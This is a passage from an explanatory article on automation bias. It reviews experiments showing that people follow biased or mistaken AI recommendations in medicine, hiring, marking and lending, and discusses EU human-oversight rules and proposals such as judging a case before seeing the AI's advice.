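Although people working alone made hardly any errors, Vicente and Matute argue that organisations often introduce AI for reasons other than accuracy, such as getting through more cases, offsetting fatigue or employing fewer people. They add that workers may follow an AI even in easy tasks, because they would be held responsible if they contradicted it and were wrong.

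This is a good answer to the objection that the situation is unrealistic, but it doesn't tell us how large the effect would be in a hospital. Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard, told Scientific American that the design of the 2023 experiments was "almost flawless" as psychology, but that they had very limited implications for physicians and the tools they use. Vicente and colleagues suspect that the harm would be greater in complex tasks, where errors are harder to spot. But a doctor may eventually learn from a biopsy that a diagnosis was wrong, a kind of correction the medical students never got.

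Warnings may also do harm that would be hard to detect in such an easy task. Vicente and Matute caution that a warning can cause undue distrust, and cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people became less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias. Vicente and Matute's own warnings did no visible harm where the AI was right, but people could classify nearly all of those samples correctly by themselves, so even someone who ignored the AI would have made few errors. Where people need the AI's help, a warning that makes them reject good advice could do more harm than good.

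Warnings may also work less well when there is no clear right answer to check the AI against. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote essays on contentious issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards made a difference.

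### Explanations instead of warnings

*When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), an independent study of hiring, tested explanations of an AI's recommendations as another remedy. Participants chose between two job candidates at a time, first alone, then with the AI's recommendations, then alone again. When the two were a man and a woman, the AI always favoured the same gender. Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have changed the recommendation, for instance that the AI would have chosen the other candidate if that person had been better educated.

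People who had seen no explanations shifted towards the AI's bias in their later decisions, much as in the Deusto experiments. Those who had seen explanations shifted the other way, so if the AI had favoured men, they leaned more towards women than before. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have provoked resistance, and point out that this could replace one bias with another. The reversal needs replication, because the analysis covered only the 130 people who had judged equally qualified candidates both before and after using the AI, about 30 in each condition.

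Only 8 of the 294 participants in Kuhl and Bush's study reported any systematic bias in the recommendations, whereas most of the Deusto participants said they had noticed errors. This is partly because Vicente and Matute asked directly whether people had detected errors, while Kuhl and Bush asked an optional, open question about whether people had noticed anything about the tool. The hiring bias was also harder to see than a wrong label on a tissue sample, because choosing a man over an equally qualified woman looks reasonable in any single case and the bias only becomes apparent over many decisions.

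## What the findings imply for rules that require human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand what they can and cannot do and interpret their output correctly. Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page puts it. Overseers also need the means to intervene and override the system, according to INNOQ's plain-language summary, *Article 14*. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

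An older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The European Commission proposed changing this article in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft that member states were discussing in March 2026 no longer seemed to contain the change.

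The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards on how to comply. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

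Vicente and Matute point out that legislation does not define what adequate supervision is or what skills overseers need. Awareness that the AI makes mistakes is a weak standard on its own, because most participants in their experiments noticed the mistakes and many followed the AI anyway. The power to override the AI isn't enough either, since many people in the 2024 study rejected its wrong verdict without reaching the right one.

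Article 22 has a related weakness, since an official who confirms every rating without thinking has still formally made the decision. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) addresses this in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations. The EDPS offers this as practical guidance and does not present it as a legal interpretation.

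### What Matute and her colleagues propose

Agudo and colleagues suggest reversing the usual procedure, so that a person decides first and the AI then gives a second opinion to alert that person to possible mistakes. An external auditor or committee would examine any disagreement and make the final decision.

Deciding first keeps the AI from influencing the person's initial judgment. The third party is included because the 2024 experiments suggested that advice given after that judgment can still make an accurate one worse. They also cite the policy scholar Ben Green, who argues that people find it harder to assess an algorithm's prediction than to make their own.

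The experiments tested only part of this procedure. People in the judgment-first group received a kind of second opinion, but they made the final decision themselves. Matute's team has not tested an AI that intervenes only when it suspects a human error, or a third party who settles disagreements.

Third-party review could be expensive. In the first 2024 experiment, 64.9% of the people who judged first misjudged at least one of the two cases the AI got right, and 66.2% correctly judged the case it got wrong. On average, they disagreed with the AI at least 1.3 times in every three cases, so at least 44% of the cases would have gone to the third party. This counts "medium" against the AI's "high" as a disagreement. More skilled judges and a more accurate AI would disagree less often. But if the person and the AI made the same mistake, the third party wouldn't review the case.

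The third party might also be swayed by the AI's verdict, as the participants were. EDPS describes a possible safeguard in which two people assess the same case in parallel, without knowing each other's decision. A committee could also discuss a case before learning the AI's conclusion.

The evidence is mixed on whether people make better final decisions if they judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation. Yan found a clear benefit among trainee teachers when the AI was wrong, while the Deusto results are compatible with no benefit. EDPS describes an experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. So specialists need protection from AI errors too, but this result doesn't show whether judging first would provide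 it. EDPS says some radiology workflows already encourage clinicians to judge first.

There is another argument for having people judge before they see the AI's advice, even if this doesn't improve their decisions. The EDPS suggests recording this first decision, where time allows, because that makes automation bias easier to detect. In the first 2024 experiment, such a record showed that some people had abandoned a correct answer. Catalan prison officials make no such record, which is partly why their rate of agreement with RisCanvi is so hard to interpret.

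### Time, incentives and blame

Agudo and colleagues also want overseers to know the system's error rate, have the skills and time to assess its output, and have incentives to disagree with it when necessary. Vicente and Matute have since tested giving people information about error rates, with limited success. The group has not tested time or incentives, but these have mattered in real cases.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a system that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, however, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to overrule the system. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Asking these advisers to judge each case before seeing the system's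 category would not have solved much, since they could not safely act on their own judgment.

Overseers who cannot do their job may still take the blame when something goes wrong. Agudo and colleagues warn that people credit the algorithm when it is accurate, but blame the human for poor oversight or automation bias when it errs. Such an overseer gives everyone a false sense of security while contributing almost nothing to the decision.

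This blame looks unfair given their own results, in which wrong assessments swayed people even when the evidence was clear. If a procedure predictably has this effect on ordinary people, the organisation that chose it bears much of the responsibility. The EDPS similarly argues that after a failure, investigators should examine the system's design and the overseer's working conditions instead of looking for a scapegoat.

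### Auditing people and algorithms together

Auditors usually focus on an algorithm's technical performance. Agudo and colleagues want them to also examine how people use it, including whether users make their own judgment before or after seeing the algorithm's assessment and whether they know its error rate.

How an auditor measures this matters. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing domestic violence risk, found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. This figure has the same problem as the agreement rate for RisCanvi.

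An auditor could learn more from cases where the system's answer is definitely wrong. In security screening, software inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, then shows screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends this technique for keeping overseers alert, but auditors could also use it to measure how many errors overseers catch. In a prison, an auditor might plant a few false risk ratings, in effect running the Deusto experiment on real officials, provided that someone removed the ratings before they affected an inmate.

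### Tests with professionals

The European Commission's own researchers have tested oversight with people who make similar decisions at work. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task, either adding numbers or repaying money in a game.

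About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third used an AI that took gender and nationality into account, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest used a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told users which AI they had, and warned those with the first that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, though they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The AI still affected the outcome. Professionals working alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

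This resembles the 2024 result, in which few people accepted the AI's wrong verdicts but many moved towards them. Judging before seeing any recommendation would have kept the AI's prejudice out of these professionals' decisions, but it would not have removed their own. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians to prefer Italian ones, and the fair AI did not remove this bias.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether teachers correct an AI's mistakes less than a colleague's. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a mark of 5 out of 10, and said that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right, so the teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

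When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were on average 1.4 points from the fair one, compared with 1.6 points for teachers who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.3 points, or 22% (p = 0.003), although the unadjusted averages differ by only about 14%. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

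Even when teachers believed that a colleague had made the mistake, their marks were still off by almost half of the original three-point error, although the correct answers were listed in front of them. The label was therefore not their main problem. Anchoring could explain the remaining error, but so could the teachers' own marking habits, because no group marked the same work without first seeing the suggested 5. Schools could easily hide a suggested mark until the teacher has chosen one. The results are a reason to try this, but the experiment did not test it.

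In the harsh version, the AI label had a clear effect on younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, though the researchers urge caution about comparing subgroups. Oversight may therefore require a different kind of competence from being educated and good with computers. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou argues that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that training should show them how and when their own judgment is likely to fail. Her team is developing such a programme for teachers.

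### When the AI is more accurate than its overseer

Human oversight can make decisions worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. Participants had nine facts about each pupil and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The two sources were equally accurate, and participants knew that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

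Participants who could adjust the recommendations were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles against 17.4 for those who could not (p = 0.04). They were no more likely to adjust the worst recommendations, changing 60% of the least accurate quarter and 64% of the rest, and they made smaller changes to the bad ones. Yet they were more confident in their predictions than people who could not intervene, which fits the Deusto group's worry about a false sense of security.

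These participants had little chance of recognising the large errors. They knew nothing about a pupil that the model did not, so nothing on the screen showed when a pupil had done much better or worse than the nine facts suggested. The Deusto volunteers and the Greek teachers, by contrast, could see the right answer. Prison officials are somewhere in between. They can't know whether an inmate will reoffend, but they may know things about the inmate that the 43 items leave out.

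The case against human overrides is strongest where the AI is far more accurate than the person checking it. Sele and Chugunova made their two sources equally accurate, but they note that algorithms generally make better forecasts than people.

Suppose that an AI diagnoses 80% of hard cases correctly and a physician 40%, and that their errors are unrelated. When only one of them is right, it would be the AI about 86% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, against 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08). If they tend to fail on the same cases, that share would be even higher. A physician who overruled the AI at every disagreement would therefore do a lot of harm. To help, the physician would have to recognise the few disagreements in which the AI was wrong.

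Judging first has drawbacks here too, because it takes time and because physicians who have committed to a wrong diagnosis may be slower to accept a correct one. A third party would face the same problem as the physician, and might do best by almost always siding with the AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whom the EDPS quotes, described the underlying irony that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working.

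The Commission study suggests that this concern arises in practice. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by following the AI completely. Because they often ignored it, those who had its help earned no more than those who worked alone.

Agudo and colleagues accept part of this objection. They think organisations should ask which decisions to automate before introducing a system, and that much greater accuracy is a reason to automate. But they reply that accuracy is only one requirement of a just decision. Judicial decisions must also be fair, ethical and open to correction, and the researchers do not think it appropriate to automate them. They can still recommend an AI second opinion in such cases because the AI would not make the decision.

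The Commission study supports them on one point. Its discriminatory models were about 91–92% accurate and its fair ones 84.5%, though the researchers did not check this on a separate set of data. An employer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen the model that favoured men.

But the same study gives reason to doubt that human overseers will provide the missing fairness. The professionals had their own biases, and in follow-up interviews they put their employer's interests ahead of their view of what was fair. The reply is therefore a stronger argument for making someone answerable for a decision, and for letting the person affected challenge it, than for expecting an overseer to make it fairer.

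It also matters less in medicine, where a patient mainly wants the right diagnosis. A doctor can still improve on a more accurate AI by noticing something the AI has no information about. The Greek teachers gave examples from their own work, such as a pupil who had been ill or a class that had missed lessons because its teacher was away.
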